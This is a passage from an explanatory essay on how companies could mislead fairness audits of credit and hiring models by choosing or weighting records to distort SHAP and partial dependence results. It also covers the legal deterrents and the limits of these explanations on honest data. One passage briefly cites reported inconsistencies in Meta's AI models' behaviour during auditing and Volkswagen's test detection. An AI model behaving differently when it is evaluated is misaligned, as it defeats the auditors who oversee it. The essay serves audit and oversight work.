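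Neither the AI Act's provisions on data access nor the New York rules require SHAP values or PD plots. The New York audit compares selection rates by sex, race and combinations of the two, so an attack on SHAP would not affect it. To manipulate the audit, a company would have to distort those rates, as in the attacks that Fukuchi's and Lafargue's groups studied. In Europe, technical standards might still recommend an explanation method. According to European Parliament Research, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems was out by October 2026, and it concerns quality management.

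The closest example is the 2022 guidance from the US insurance commissioners, which asks insurers for plots like those PD produces. A regulator who receives only these plots has the lowest level of access.

When no rule requires SHAP, a company that offers it is most likely trying to argue that a gap has an acceptable cause. The auditor then has more leverage than the published scenario suggests, because it can refuse to consider the argument unless it picks the records itself.

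### Has anyone done this outside research?

The papers that introduced the attacks on SHAP and PD report no case of a company choosing or editing records to mislead an audit. Baniecki and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they "sincerely hope such data poisoning is not occurring in practice". A sceptic could fairly say that the threat is hypothetical and that auditors have more ordinary problems, such as missing documentation.

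The lack of reported cases is only mildly reassuring. A successful selection looks like an ordinary sample, so outsiders would have no reason to report it. There may have been few opportunities, since the rules above do not depend on SHAP. A company would not need much expertise either, because Laberge and colleagues published their code, which finds the weights within minutes.

Lafargue and colleagues cite Volkswagen as a precedent for this kind of dishonesty. The company built cars that detected emissions tests and lowered their emissions only while the tests were running. The paper also mentions documented inconsistencies in how Meta's AI models behaved during auditing. Both cases involve the product under test rather than the choice of data, so they resemble the attacks that alter a model. The Volkswagen case is still instructive because the deception came to light after researchers measured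 emissions on the road, outside the official test.

None of this shows how common biased selection is. Even without suspecting a particular company, an auditor has reason to prefer a procedure that works whether or not the company is honest. Such a procedure would also detect favourable samples that a company picked without meaning to mislead anyone.

### Would privacy keep the records from an auditor?

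The published scenario depends on the company refusing to share its full records, and the law sometimes gives it grounds to refuse. The amended AI Act allows developers to process special categories of personal data to detect bias, provided that no other party gets access to the data. In EU law these categories include ethnic origin and health, but not sex or age. A company could cite the access condition to refuse a private auditor's request for the race data it had collected for its own bias checks.

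The condition is a weaker argument against a supervisor, who has a right to the development datasets under Article 74. It also doesn't justify letting the company choose the sample, since a random sample of the same size would reveal no more personal data.

Auditors can sometimes get records without the company's help. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, using scores obtained from a Florida sheriff's office through a public-records request. The company that made COMPAS did not choose those records. Lafargue and colleagues cite the investigation as an audit that exposed significant biases. But ProPublica could not query the model, so it could compare outcomes between groups but not compute SHAP values.

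### Would the threat of a fine be enough?

Companies that give authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can face fines under the AI Act. The maximum is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For breaches of most duties concerning high-risk systems, it is €15 million or 3%. (Smaller companies face lower limits.)

Suppose a large company's model breaks the rules and honest records would certainly reveal it. If the company instead chooses which records to supply, suppose the authority discovers both the breach and the deception one time in ten. At the maximum fines, the company would pay 3% of turnover if it supplied honest records. If it selected them, it would pay 4% one time in ten, or 0.4% on average. Real fines would usually be lower and a scandal has other costs, but a fine deters little if the authority is unlikely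 to notice the selection.

Statistical tests on the scores rarely detect the manipulation, but an inspection might, because the company's search for weights leaves files. The amendment on EUR-Lex allows the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body, to enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to preserve its data. The office may also appoint independent auditors. It has exclusive responsibility for only some systems, mainly those built on the same company's general-purpose models and those in very large online platforms. A typical credit model would fall to a national authority, which has similar inspection powers under the EU's general market surveillance rules. An inspector who found the weights would have much stronger evidence than any test of the sample.

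The wording of the request also matters. If an authority asks for "a sample" and the company sends 200 genuine records from a weighted draw, the company can argue that it gave no false information. The same draw would be a false answer to a request for 200 records drawn at random from all male applicants. The wording would not matter under the liability rule that Lafargue and colleagues assume, which covers any sample that prevents a proper evaluation.

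These fines apply only when a company misleads a public authority in reply to a request. They don't cover a company that misleads a consultant it hired or publishes a flattering SHAP chart on its website, although other laws may apply.

### What a small value misses on honest data

The model may still discriminate even if the auditor draws the records itself, everything is in order and the Shapley value for sex is close to zero.

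Laberge and colleagues illustrate this with two models that classify every record in a small artificial dataset correctly. The models therefore make the same decision about every person, and one group does worse under both. But the global Shapley value of the sensitive feature is −1 for the first model and 0 for the second, which relies on a correlated feature instead. Laberge and colleagues call the second model "indirectly" unfair.

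Whether the difference matters depends partly on the law. Lafargue and colleagues cite *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that a hiring process can be illegal because of its unequal results, even if it doesn't use the protected attribute. The employer could defend its requirements only by showing that they related to the job. Under that standard, a Shapley value of zero for race is no defence. Shapley values can help identify which features produce the gap, but deciding whether those features are relevant requires knowledge of the job.

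PD has the same limitation. In their poster *Explainable Machine Learning for Fairness*, Loftus, Hansen and Bynum give a simulated example in which a feature X affects the outcome Y both directly and through another feature, M:

M = ½X³ + noise  
Y = M² − ½X² + noise

Suppose a model has learned the formula for Y exactly. A PD calculation changes X from 0 to 2 and leaves M alone, so the average prediction falls by 2. But M averages about 4 among people with X = 2 and 0 among people with X = 0, and this difference adds 16 to the first group's average prediction. That group's average prediction is therefore 14 higher, even though the PD curve slopes down. If X were age and M were experience, an auditor who looked only at the curve for age could misjudge which age group the model favours.

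Loftus and colleagues propose causal dependence plots, which can show direct, indirect or total effects. Drawing them requires some knowledge of what causes what. The company and the auditor might disagree about that too, and the company would have an interest in the causal account that makes the effect look small.

An average can also hide opposite effects in different groups. Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, simulated 2,000 job seekers whose chance of an interview rose with experience. It also rose with age for one gender and fell with age for the other. Only 42% of the job seekers applied, because people of one gender were much more likely to drop out as they got older. The two genders applied at rates of 63% and 23%, so the one that applied more often made up just under half of the job seekers but about 70% of the applicants.

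Suppose a model's score rises by 0.1 per decade of age for the gender that applies more often and falls by 0.1 per decade for the other. A PD curve computed on the applicants rises by about 0.04 per decade. The same model's curve computed on all the job seekers is almost flat. Both datasets are genuine, but neither curve shows that the score falls by 0.1 per decade for one gender. Separate curves for each gender, which Hansen and Loftus also use, would show it, but the auditor has to know which groups to separate.

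Hansen and Loftus also trained a model with experience as its only input, so it has no PD curve for gender. In the simulation, however, experience grows with age at different rates for the two genders, possibly because of earlier unfairness, and the model's predictions reflect that difference.

They conclude by questioning whether an auditor who cannot look inside the model should use any model-agnostic explanation, meaning one that relies only on a model's inputs and outputs. That goes further than their examples justify, because they studied PD and its close variants and left SHAP for future work. An auditor can also find direct dependence without looking inside the model, by changing the sex in a real person's record and seeing the score change. Their criticism is much stronger against the conclusion that a flat curve or a small value means there is no discrimination. For the model that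 uses only experience, an auditor would have to ask why experience differs between the genders and how much of it the job requires.
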